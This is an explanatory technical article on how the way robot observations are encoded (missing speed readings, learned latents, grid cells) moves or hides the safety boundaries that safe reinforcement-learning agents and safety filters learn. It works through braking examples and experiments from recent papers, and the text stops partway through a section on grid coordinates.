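# How the encoding of observations shapes the safety boundaries that control agents learn

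## What is an observation encoding, and where does a safety constraint bind?

An observation encoding is the function that turns the state of the world into the numbers a control agent receives. For a warehouse robot, the state includes its position and speed among shelves and people, and the encoding might produce a list of range readings, the index of a grid square, or a vector that a neural network has compressed from a camera image. The agent learns only from those numbers. If it must keep to a safety constraint, such as never hitting anything, it has to work out from them where the constraint starts to limit what it may do, and a poor encoding can shift or hide that boundary.

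### States, observations and policies

A state is a description of the world complete enough that, together with the next action, it determines what happens next, or at least the probability of each outcome. An observation is what the agent receives instead of the state. The encoder, in the broad sense, is everything that turns states into observations, including the sensors. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run.

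Textbook definitions tend to leave out the encoder. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions, as most of the field does. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the single letter *s* for "a state or observation". This shorthand is harmless when the observation contains all the information in the state, but often it doesn't. For example, a single range reading gives distance but not speed. Work on robots that act from camera images has to distinguish observations from states. In Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, the observations are colour images plus the robot's readings of its own body. A learned encoder maps these to a vector, called a latent, and the safety mechanism operates on that vector.

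The choice of input can considerably affect both reward and safety. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the same tasks from either a vector of body, compass and lidar (laser range) readings or a 64 × 64 pixel image. On three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward from images, and the limit on unsafe events became harder to meet, especially when the camera showed the robot from outside. On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from pixels, including one that ignored safety. The experiments measured an effect of switching inputs, but they don't isolate the effect of encoding, because the switch to images also changed the sensor, the network and possibly the information available.

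### Budgets and state-wise constraints

The standard way to write a safety requirement into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, a number that is positive when something bad happens, and a budget. Most authors write the budget as *d*, but the braking example needs that letter for distance, so let the budget be *b*. The agent then seeks the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

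C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and E averages over starting states and chance. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted formulation in the literature.

In that same benchmark, a policy counts as safe when its total cost per episode averages below 25. If each step of contact with an obstacle costs one unit, a "safe" policy may still spend two dozen steps per episode in contact. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that averaging over starting states also allows any particular state to be unsafe as long as the average is acceptable. Suppose a robot starts from ten positions with equal probability, and it crashes at a cost of 10 from one of them and incurs no cost from the other nine. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets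 a budget of 1 even though it crashes every time it starts from that one position.

A state-wise constraint closes that gap by applying at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, formalise it as a limit on the cost of each transition, and their first example is collision avoidance for cars. A robot near a wall must never enter the failure set, the set of states in which the constraint is already violated. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a cumulative constraint with a zero threshold becomes a state-wise one, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out a positive cost at any step. The problem is still not easy to learn with a zero budget, because as violations become rarer, the agent gets less signal about what causes them.

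### Two senses of "bind"

In optimisation theory, a budget binds when the optimal policy uses all of it and a slightly larger budget would let the agent earn more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1. The constraint binds because it moves the minimum from x = 0 to x = 1. If we replace the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ, and minimise x² + λ(1 − x) instead, the minimum is again at x = 1 when λ = 2. This value of λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it equals the rate at which the best value would improve if the constraint loosened slightly.

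In a CMDP, the multiplier converts cost into units of reward. Many algorithms raise it while the policy exceeds its budget and lower it while the policy is under budget, but never below zero. At the optimum of any CMDP, either the multiplier is zero or the policy meets the constraint exactly (*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). A positive multiplier at the optimum therefore means the budget is binding. Because the multiplier is a single number for the whole policy, it doesn't show where in the world the constraint binds.

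A state-wise constraint binds at the states where it rules out actions. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes how the safe actions depend on the system's distance from the region where failure is unavoidable. Far from that region, every action is safe. At its edge, only the actions that keep the system from entering are safe. Inside it, no action can guarantee safety.

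Some methods bring the two senses together by giving each state its own multiplier. Ma and colleagues trained a network to output these multipliers and interpreted them as a rough map, with values that are zero where the constraint is slack, finite and positive at the boundary, and growing without limit where no policy can satisfy the constraint. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network's generalisation from one state to others amplifies the oscillations that multiplier methods are already prone to.

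### Why the boundary lies outside the failure set

Consider a robot at distance *d* from a wall, moving towards it at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*. The failure set is simple: the robot has reached the wall. But a robot half a metre from the wall may already be certain to hit it. Under full braking it needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers v²/(2a). It can avoid the wall only if

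d ≥ v²/(2a)

With v = 2 m/s and a = 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 1 m. At 0.8 m from the wall, the robot is not touching anything or violating any constraint, but even if it brakes fully, it will hit the wall about 0.55 seconds later at roughly 0.9 m/s. At 1.2 m, it can still stop before reaching the wall.

The recoverable set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set for all future time, and its edge is the safety boundary. In the example, the boundary is a curve in distance and speed that passes through 0.25 m at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s. There is a gap between the boundary and the wall because braking takes time, and it widens with the square of the speed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, where the recoverable set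 shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed rises.

Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues call the recoverable set the maximal safe set. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe set" for every state that currently satisfies the constraint, and "safety boundary" for d = 0, the obstacle itself.

When the robot chooses actions at intervals, the boundary becomes a narrow band where bolder actions are already unsafe but more cautious ones are still safe. Suppose it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Coasting for one interval at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m, so coasting is unsafe once the robot is closer than 1.2 m, although braking still works down to 1 m.

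A safety boundary can be too strict or too loose, and Yang and colleagues show both errors in a braking task with a stationary obstacle. They required the vehicle to keep a distance of at least k·v² from the obstacle, where v is its speed. With k = 0.05, the rule matches the true boundary for their vehicle, which brakes at up to 10 m/s². With k = 0.5, it requires ten times the stopping distance, and the vehicle slowed immediately in places where it could have held its speed for a while. Ruling out safe actions or states in this way is called conservatism. A planner that checked for collisions only a few steps ahead made the opposite error, driving too aggressively and crashing from some starting states inside the recoverable set. Checking ten steps ahead nearly removed the problem.

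An agent can fail to learn the boundary even when it observes the right quantities. Hao and colleagues trained five methods on a similar task whose state consisted of only distance and speed, and tested each policy from the same 15 starts. Three of the five policies broke the physical stopping condition from at least one start. A bad encoding cannot explain those failures, so when an agent with a cruder encoding crashes, the encoding may not be the cause.

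### The tools that represent the boundary

A margin function maps each state to a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, often a signed distance. In the braking example it is *d*. The margin alone does not locate the safety boundary. That requires the lowest margin the robot will reach from a given state onwards if it acts as safely as possible, which here is d − v²/(2a). At 0.8 m and 2 m/s, the current margin is +0.8 but the lowest margin is −0.2, because the robot can no longer stop in time.

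The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest L for which |f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L‖s − s′‖ for every pair of inputs. With a = 2 m/s², the stopping distance v²/(2a) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 over speeds up to 2 m/s and 2 over speeds up to 4 m/s, because the curve gets steeper as speed increases. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

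A cost critic is the agent's learned estimate of the cost it will accumulate from a given state onwards. The estimate depends on the policy as well as the physics, so early in training, a clumsy policy produces high estimates even at states where a competent one could brake safely. The critic takes the encoding as its input because the agent has no other information about the state.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects any it classifies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that does the checking, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for intervening. Some filters take over only when the agent reaches the safety boundary. Others use a control barrier function, which is positive on a safe set, and limit how fast its value may fall, so corrections begin earlier and are gentler. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute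 in advance from a finite model of the world. It lists the allowed actions for each cell, which is a region the model treats as one unit.

### What an encoding can do to the boundary

An encoding can merge states that lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Suppose the robot observes its distance but not its speed. At 1 m, it may be moving at 1 m/s and able to stop in time, or at 3 m/s and unable to. Both states belong to the same fiber (the set of all states that share one observation), so an agent acting on that observation alone must treat them alike.

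An encoding can also keep every state distinct but rescale the distances to the boundary. Suppose the robot receives 1/*d* instead of *d*, along with its speed. Moving from 1.1 m to 0.9 m at 2 m/s crosses the boundary and changes the reading by 0.20, while the same 0.2 m step from 5.1 m to 4.9 m changes it by only 0.008. Dividing the distance by a sensor range of 100 m instead shrinks the change at the crossing to 0.002, which a little noise or error in the cost critic can obscure.

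Finally, an encoding can add jumps near the boundary, where an arbitrarily small change of state changes the encoding by a fixed amount. If a proximity flag switches from 0 to 1 at 1.05 m, two positions a millimetre apart on either side of that threshold differ by a full unit in the encoding, although they are almost equally dangerous. Merging and jumping often occur together. If the robot rounds its distance to the nearest half metre, 0.8 m and 1.2 m are both encoded as 1.0, but at 2 m/s a collision is certain only from 0.8 m. The same rounding encodes 1.24 m and 1.26 m as half a metre apart, although the robot can avoid a collision from either distance at that speed.

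## When does an encoding make the boundary impossible to learn?

If an encoding produces the same observation on both sides of the safety boundary, an agent that relies on that observation alone can't learn where the boundary lies, however long it trains. The agent may still learn a stricter boundary that keeps it safe. How much stricter depends on what the encoding leaves out, and in some systems even the strictest boundary doesn't keep the agent safe.

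### What a shared observation forces on the agent

The fiber of an observation z is the set of states x for which E(x) = z, where E is the encoder. A policy that receives only z gives each action the same probability in every state of the fiber, and a safety filter that receives z and a proposed action makes the same decision in all of those states. If an action is unsafe in even one state of the fiber that the robot can reach, a filter that must never allow an unsafe action has to block it in every state of the fiber.

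The braking robot again has maximum braking of 2 m/s² and speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, but now it can't observe its speed. At 2 m/s it needs 1 m to stop. Since a distance reading doesn't rule out that speed, the robot must brake fully once the reading falls to 1 m, even if it is moving at 0.5 m/s and could safely wait until 0.0625 m. At 0.5 m/s, it then stops about 0.94 m from the wall and can never move closer. Two thirds of the combinations of distances below 1 m and speeds up to 2 m/s are recoverable, but the robot has to brake in all of them.

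The loss depends on which speeds the robot can reach. With a mechanical limit of 0.5 m/s, distance alone would be nearly enough, because the robot could approach to 0.0625 m before braking. With a top speed of 3 m/s, it would have to brake at 2.25 m.

A learning agent does not apply this worst-case rule automatically. A cost critic trained by least squares converges to the average cost over the states that share an observation, weighted by how often they occur in training, so the learned boundary depends on the training data as well as the physics. At 0.5 m, a crash is unavoidable above about 1.41 m/s. If the training speeds at that reading are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, 29% of the approaches end in a crash even under full braking. The critic therefore estimates 0.29 crashes for every approach, although each one ends in either zero crashes or one. If most training approaches were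 slow, the estimate would be close to zero and a fast approach would look safe.

Even if every state in a fiber is recoverable, there may be no single action that is safe in all of them. For example, a robot may be approaching a narrow post too fast to stop, with a sensor that reports the distance to the post but not which side it is on. If the post is slightly to the left, the robot must steer right, and if it is slightly to the right, the robot must steer left.

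### Which latents contain no unsafe state

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, formally define the stricter boundary. They encode every unsafe state and remove the resulting latents. The remaining latents form the induced safe set, written (E(Sᶜ))ᶜ, where E is the encoder, S is the set of safe states and the superscript c means "everything outside". Any state whose latent lies in the induced set is safe, but a safe state is excluded if it shares its latent with an unsafe one. In the braking example, if "unsafe" means unrecoverable, the induced set contains only distances of at least 1 m.

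An encoder can sometimes discard information without affecting whether the safety boundary can be learned. Lutkus and colleagues simulated a controlled car that had to stay at least 4.5 units away from another car moving in a straight line. The full state had six numbers, and the encoder kept only three, which gave the relative position of the two cars and the controlled car's heading. Discarding the cars' absolute positions did no harm because all states with the same encoding still had the same distance between the cars.

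The design needed a margin for errors in the latent model, which predicts how the latent will move. The margin is Le/α, where e is an upper bound on the prediction error, L is the barrier function's Lipschitz constant, and α times the function's value is the fastest it may decrease. In the simulation, an unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit pushed the cars together, L was 1 and α was 2, so the margin was 0.5 units. Lutkus and colleagues therefore enforced a separation of 5 units instead of 4.5, and the car reached its target without breaking the limit.

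A designer can also detect missing information by measuring the model's error. If the braking robot observes only distance, that distance shrinks at a speed the robot doesn't observe. For speeds between 0 and 2 m/s, the best fixed prediction is 1 m/s, which can be wrong by up to 1 m/s.

### A failure that leaves no trace

Some missing quantities cause no model error at all. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system of two coordinates, x and y:

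x′ = u + εy

y′ = bx − ky

The prime denotes a rate of change and u is the control input. The encoder keeps x and discards y, so z = x. The margin function is h = (1 − x) − ℓy with ℓ > 0, so the system becomes less safe as y grows.

Suppose ε is zero, so y has no influence on x, and k is negative, so y grows by itself. Two runs start at x = 0 with no control applied. If y also starts at 0, nothing changes and the margin stays at 1. If y starts at 0.1, with k = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, then y grows as 0.1eᵗ and the margin is 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which reaches zero after about three time units and then falls without limit. In both runs, the latent and the control input stay at zero, the latent model x′ = u is exactly right, and a barrier function of 1 − z equals 1 throughout.

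No other function of the latent would do better. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of the latent that never exceeds the true margin. No such function exists here, because it would need a single finite value at z = 0, and the true margin on that fiber is unbounded below. Every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the induced safe set of Lutkus and colleagues is empty and the system does not contradict their theorem.

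A runtime monitor cannot detect the failure either. Any computation on the past latents and actions gives the same output in the safe and unsafe runs, because its inputs are identical. Checking the model's prediction error would therefore fail, as would a recurrent network with unlimited memory. Only changing the encoder or adding another sensor could make the two runs distinguishable.

The proof depends on the margin having no lower limit along the fiber. If we replace ℓy with ℓ·tanh(y), which never exceeds ℓ, the robot is safe whenever x ≤ 1 − ℓ, however large y becomes. Many physical quantities have limits, so the example shows that total failure is possible, but not how common it is. A bounded quantity can still vary by more than the available margin.

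### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

To measure how much safety varies within a fiber, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state x_z on each one and define the fiber defect as

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)]

where x ranges over the reachable states on the fiber and sup is, in effect, the maximum. The defect is the largest amount by which the true margin can fall below its value at the reference state. For the braking robot without a speed reading, let h be the lowest future margin, d − v²/4, and let the reference be a stationary robot. The defect is then 1 m at every distance, which is exactly the metre that the robot had to give up.

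The defect leads to a bound on true safety in two steps. Let φ be a control barrier function on the latent, with Lipschitz constant L and decay rate α. Under the latent model, φ never falls faster than αφ. The real latent can deviate from the model by up to e, which adds at most Le to the rate of decrease. So if φ starts at or above −Le/α, it never falls below that value.

The next step goes from the latent to the state. The designer must calibrate φ so that φ(z) is no higher than the true margin at the reference state. The actual state may be worse than the reference by up to D(z). Together these give

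h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Le/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. This floor is negative, so by itself it limits how badly the system can violate the constraint without ruling a violation out. To obtain a guarantee, the designer has to subtract both margins from φ and then check that the controller can enforce the stricter barrier.

### Why some hidden quantities cost only a finite margin

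Detectability, a condition from control theory, separates tolerable losses of information from those that make the boundary impossible to learn. A system is detectable if any part of its state that cannot be determined from the observations settles by itself. Two runs that produce the same observations may start in different states, but the difference between their states shrinks to zero over time.

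Suppose differences in a hidden coordinate shrink at rate k, the coordinate starts with magnitude at most V₀, and the rest of the system pushes it at a rate of at most w. Its magnitude then never exceeds V₀ + w/k, so two states on the same fiber differ in that coordinate by at most twice that. If the margin changes by at most M per unit of the hidden coordinate, the fiber defect is at most 2M(V₀ + w/k).

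A finite margin may still be too large to be useful. Mootz and colleagues held x at 0.5 in their two-coordinate system, with b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and started y between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier was always 0.5, whatever the value of k. With k = 0.8, y never exceeded 0.8, so the defect was 0.4 and the true margin stayed at or above 0.1. With k = 0.5, y settled at 1 and the true margin fell to zero. At lower positive values of k, y settled at a level where the system was unsafe.

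For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove an almost exact condition for when an encoding makes the boundary impossible to learn. If the margin doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself, every calibrated barrier carries over to the real system with a finite margin. If it does depend on one, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and it excludes some degenerate cases and hidden quantities on the border between growth and decay. An engineer with a linear model can check the condition before training anything.

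### Measuring the defect of learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues then studied the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart balances a pole. The cart had to stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. An encoder that kept only the pole's angle and angular speed was useless for keeping the cart within this limit, although those two numbers are enough to keep the pole upright. Two runs with identical pole readings left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds.

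They also trained 60 small neural encoders that compressed the four state variables into a two-variable latent. Half had to predict only the latent's motion and an expert controller's actions. The other half also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent. This extra requirement reduced the average error in the recovered position from 0.139 m to 0.006 m without worsening imitation of the expert.

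Model error did not reflect this improvement. It was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the extra target (1.29 against 0.96), and the two ranges overlapped. However, the median estimated fiber defect fell from 0.803 to 0.032, with no overlap. Two states with nearly the same latent could differ in their distance from the centre of the track by about 1.6 m without the extra target, and by about 6 cm with it. With α = 4, the estimated margins left some of the track usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra target, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that the team could assess.

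This is one of the few experiments to hold the task fixed and vary only how the encoder is trained. The controllers kept the cart on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders, including most of the ordinary ones, so the experiment does not show that the better encoders prevented crashes. The encoders differed in whether anyone could establish from the latent that the controller was safe. The defect estimates also required samples of the true state, which a robot working from camera images would not have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses labelled data to estimate a related quantity, the overlap between safe and hazardous transitions.

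### Wax, rice and missing sensors

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a real robot arm to test the effect of missing information. They used world models, which combine a learned encoder with a learned model that predicts how actions change the latent. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations don't reveal whether the system is violating the constraint now, from prediction gaps, where a violation is visible once it happens but the observations don't give enough warning.

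To create an estimation gap, the researchers had the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and required it to keep the wax below 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows some melting but not the temperature, which an infrared camera measures directly. They trained one safety filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, then ran each 20 times. The filter that used both lifted the pan in time in every trial, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

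Kim and colleagues propose diagnosing such gaps with mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the state is safe. They divide it by the initial uncertainty, so 0 means the observation provides no information about safety and 1 means it fully determines whether the state is safe. For the wax task, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. The colour images looked much better when judged by classification accuracy, at 87%, partly because most of the data were safe. The mutual information scores are lower bounds estimated with a linear classifier on the encoder's output, so a low score may also mean that the classifier missed information that was there.

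They then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. In this method, called multimodal supervision, the extra sensor shapes the latent during training and is absent in use. The table compares the three wax filters. Its last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the wax's infrared brightness when the filter intervened. Failure began at a brightness of 0.75.

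| Input in use | Reconstructed in training | Normalised mutual information | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 0.22 | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 0.85 | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 0.15 | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter worked even though its input contained no more information about temperature. An analysis of the encoding's fibers, the sets of states that produce the same observation, suggests why. Cool wax and hot wax can look alike, but lifting the pan is safe for both, so the filter can lift it early without telling them apart. The filter still didn't learn where the boundary was. It stepped in earlier on average than the filter with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures.

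The prediction gap arose because the bottle was opaque and might be empty or full of rice. The camera images showed spills but not the bottle's contents, of which a touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once. Mutual information did not reveal this gap because the camera scored 0.962 for recognising spills that had already happened, so Kim and colleagues also tested predictions 16 steps ahead. Where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

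They dealt with this gap by making the filters more cautious. Using recorded spills, they set each filter's threshold so that it should let through about 12% of spilling movements. In new tests, both filters allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where every pour is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only filter 18%. The camera-only filter therefore refused pours from empty and full bottles at almost the same rate, as one would expect if the two share a fiber. Calibration restored safety by making the filter refuse more pours, including harmless ones, but it could not enable the filter to tell full bottles from empty ones.

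### When a history is enough

An agent can sometimes recover a missing quantity, such as velocity, by remembering earlier observations. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe a robot whose single camera image reveals its position but not its velocity, which it needs in order to brake. A few recent images supply both. They call a system m-step decodable if the observations and actions of the last m steps always determine the current state.

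Two exact distance readings 0.1 seconds apart are enough to work out the braking robot's speed, given the known braking or acceleration between them. If each reading can be wrong by 1 cm, however, the speed estimate can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, which at 2 m/s changes the estimated stopping distance by about 0.2 m. If the robot rounds distances to the nearest half metre, two identical readings are compatible with any speed from zero to almost 5 m/s, so it needs a longer history of readings.

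Learning from longer histories can take many more samples. Efroni and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow exponentially with m. The growth comes from the number of distinct histories the agent may have to tell apart.

A history can also help when it never determines the state exactly. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study agents with a budget on expected cost that keep only the last l actions and the observations around them. Their main assumption is filter stability, where "filter" means the rule that updates beliefs about the hidden state and has nothing to do with safety filters. Suppose two observers begin with different beliefs and then receive the same observations and actions. Under filter stability, the gap between their beliefs shrinks by at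 least a factor of 1 − κ at each step, so old information gradually stops mattering. Discarding it then changes the expected total cost by at most

2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that tightens its budget by this amount will meet the original one.

The bound falls quickly as the history length l grows, but it starts high. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent must remember 11 actions for the bound to drop below 0.1. Zaccaria and colleagues tested a 7 × 7 grid with five possible observations and four actions, where a table of all histories of that length would have about 10¹⁵ entries. Shorter histories did well in their simulations, and both reward and constraint satisfaction improved as the histories grew. The guarantee covers expected total cost, averaged over the policies produced during training, so an agent can still enter the failure set.

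For state-wise safety, the agent can track every state that is consistent with its history. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines this tracking with a shield that restricts the available actions. The history usually rules out some of the states that produce the current observation, so the shield can permit more actions than one that uses only that observation.

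Memory helps only if the hidden quantity affects something the agent observes. In the two-coordinate system of Mootz and colleagues, a nonzero ε lets y influence x, and an observer can calculate y as (x′ − u)/ε. But if ε is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in measuring x′ becomes an error of 1 in y. Memory was not enough in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which a vehicle heats up inside a hot region but looks burnt only after it leaves. Although the world model had a recurrent memory, the filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle inside, where it overheated without any visible sign. Heat accumulates there at a fixed rate, so two vehicles that start at different temperatures keep the same difference until they reach a limit. An observer cannot distinguish them using images from inside the region.

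### Changing the reward when the observation is fixed

If the agent can neither observe nor infer the missing quantity, its designer can still train it to keep a larger distance. Hao (2026) tried this in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past two pillars. The policy received the arm tip's position and velocity and the target's location, but nothing about the pillars. Their average positions never changed, so the policy could learn them by trial and error, but their radius and a random drift of up to 15 mm remained hidden. The arm could pass through the pillars without detecting contact, so even a perfect memory would not have revealed their size.

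The reward initially penalised collisions and included a small penalty for each step, so it favoured short paths and gave no incentive to keep a distance from the pillars. At the training radius of 30 mm, the policy passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. Hao then added a penalty that began 80 mm from a pillar's surface and increased towards it, and the clearance rose to 47.9 mm.

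The difference affected success rates when the pillars were larger. At the training radius, both policies reached the target without a collision in more than 92% of attempts. At 40 mm, the success rate was 94.3% with the added penalty and 32.9% without it, and at 55 mm it was 89.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it. These are averages over 30 training runs for each reward. Increasing the collision penalty alone by a factor of 25 or 50 had little effect, raising the average clearance to only 9.9 mm and 17.3 mm.

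Missing information about the pillars was not the main cause of the collisions. When Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions and clearances but kept the original reward, it still collided in 83.1% of attempts at a radius of 55 mm, against 90.4% without that information. Hao suggests that this reward discouraged collisions too weakly to make a detour worthwhile, but did not test this explanation. With both the added penalty and full observation, the policy collided in at most 1.2% of attempts at that radius.

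The larger margin is a fixed buffer around pillars of the training size. It shrinks by 1 mm for every millimetre that the radius grows, because a policy that cannot observe the radius follows the same path regardless of it. At a radius of 55 mm, the average clearance was still 22.9 mm, but it varied between runs and targets, and 5.3% of attempts ended in a collision. When the pillars were small, the buffer also made paths about 19% longer than those of the policy without the added penalty.

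## How does dividing observations into cells move the boundary?

When an encoding divides observations into cells, the learned safety boundary can only run along cell edges. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s and observes only which 0.4 m cell its distance falls in. The true boundary, at 1.0 m, lies in the middle of the cell from 0.8 to 1.2 m. A worst-case method must treat the whole cell as unsafe, so the boundary moves out to 1.2 m.

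A cost critic can move the boundary the other way because it averages over its visits. If nine in ten visits at that speed fall between 1.0 and 1.2 m, it estimates 0.1 crashes per visit for the whole cell. An agent that tolerates this estimate accepts the whole cell, so its boundary moves to 0.8 m, where a crash is already certain. Competent driving skews the data this way because a robot that brakes as soon as it enters the cell has slowed down by the time it passes 1.0 m, so it rarely visits the dangerous half at full speed.

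Shifting the grid by 0.2 m would put a cell edge at 1.0 m and remove both errors, but only at this speed. The boundary is a curve in distance and speed, and the edges of rectangular cells can't follow it. If the robot also groups speeds into cells 0.5 m/s wide, a worst-case method must treat 1.5 m/s like 2 m/s and classifies distances below 1.2 m as unsafe, although a robot at 1.5 m/s could stop within 0.56 m.

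### Computing a shield on a grid

For most systems there is no simple formula for the stopping distance, so engineers compute the boundary from the grid itself. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe the standard construction of a shield. It needs a model that gives, for each state s and action a, the set δ(s, a) of states that can come next. A cell C has a transition to a cell C′ under action a if at least one state in C can move into C′:

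C → C′ under a, if δ(s, a) overlaps C′ for some s in C

The algorithm starts with the cells that lie entirely inside the safe region. It then removes every cell that has no safe action, meaning that every action has at least one transition out of the current set. Each removal can make other cells unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining cells are called the fixpoint, and in each of them the shield allows exactly those actions whose transitions all stay in the fixpoint.

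The construction amounts to a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks any cell that the action might lead to. The opponent can make every move the real system can, so a controller that always wins the game is also safe in reality. However, the opponent can also make sequences of moves that the real system can't, so a controller that is safe in reality may lose the game.

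### Why errors accumulate

A cell's number doesn't record where in the cell the system was, so after every step the opponent may continue from any state in the new cell, including states the system could not have reached.

For the braking robot, this adds up quickly. Suppose it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, with distance cells of 0.4 m, speed cells of 0.2 m/s and a separate cell for standing still. Full braking lowers its speed by exactly one cell per step, so from just under 2 m/s it stops after ten steps and less than 1 m. But if it starts a step at the edge of a distance cell nearest the wall, moving even 1 cm takes it into the next cell. The opponent can place it at that edge before each step, so in the finite model the robot may cross ten cells while braking. At this speed, the fixpoint therefore keeps only cells at least 4 m from the wall. Rounding at every step loses 3 m of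 usable space, compared with 0.2 m when the boundary was rounded once.

Smaller distance cells reduce the loss. The shield requires 2 m with cells of 0.2 m, 1.5 m with cells of 0.1 m, and the true 1 m with cells of 1 cm. The separate cell for standing still also matters, because without it a stationary robot would share a cell with one moving forward at 0.1 m/s. The opponent could then keep the robot moving forward however hard the robot braked, and if the robot couldn't reverse, the algorithm would remove every cell.

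In that example, each transition is possible from some state, but the sequence is impossible. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of error. To find which cells the system can reach from a given cell, many tools enclose the possible next states in a simple shape such as a box. The box may overlap cells that no state in the original cell can reach, which adds spurious transitions to the model.

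Peper and colleagues measured what share of the truly safe cells they could verify for three systems with fixed controllers. On grids of 100 × 100 cells, they verified 93–94% for a simple linear system and 84–90% for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. For a vehicle described by its position and heading, they verified only 22–27%, even with 216,000 cells.

These figures reflect more than collision avoidance, because the vehicle also had to reach a goal. Some cells failed because the model allowed the vehicle to stay in them forever. Peper and colleagues removed such loops after checking that the real vehicle would leave the cell. This raised the verified share from 24% to 63% for a model built from sampled transitions, but only from 19% to 20% for a model built from boxes. Sampling adds no spurious transitions, but it can miss real ones, so its guarantee is only statistical.

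For the hill-climbing car, splitting only the cells where the verifier had reported a violation that could not happen raised the verified share from 8% to between 42% and 43%, as the grid grew from 400 cells to about 6,500. It didn't help with the vehicle.

### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

Making cells smaller everywhere soon requires much more computation, because halving their width in four dimensions multiplies their number by 16. Brorholt and colleagues instead change the coordinates in which they draw the grid. Their first example is a harmonic oscillator, a system whose state (x, y) moves in a circle around the origin. A round obstacle sits at the origin. Any state outside the obstacle stays safe forever, because its distance from the origin never changes.

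On a grid of 1 × 1 cells with a time step of 1.2, the shield algorithm marks every cell as unsafe. It starts with the four cells around the origin, since each contains part of the obstacle. The state (1, 0) lies outside these cells but moves to about (0.36, −0.93), inside one of them, so the cell containing (1, 0) is unsafe too.

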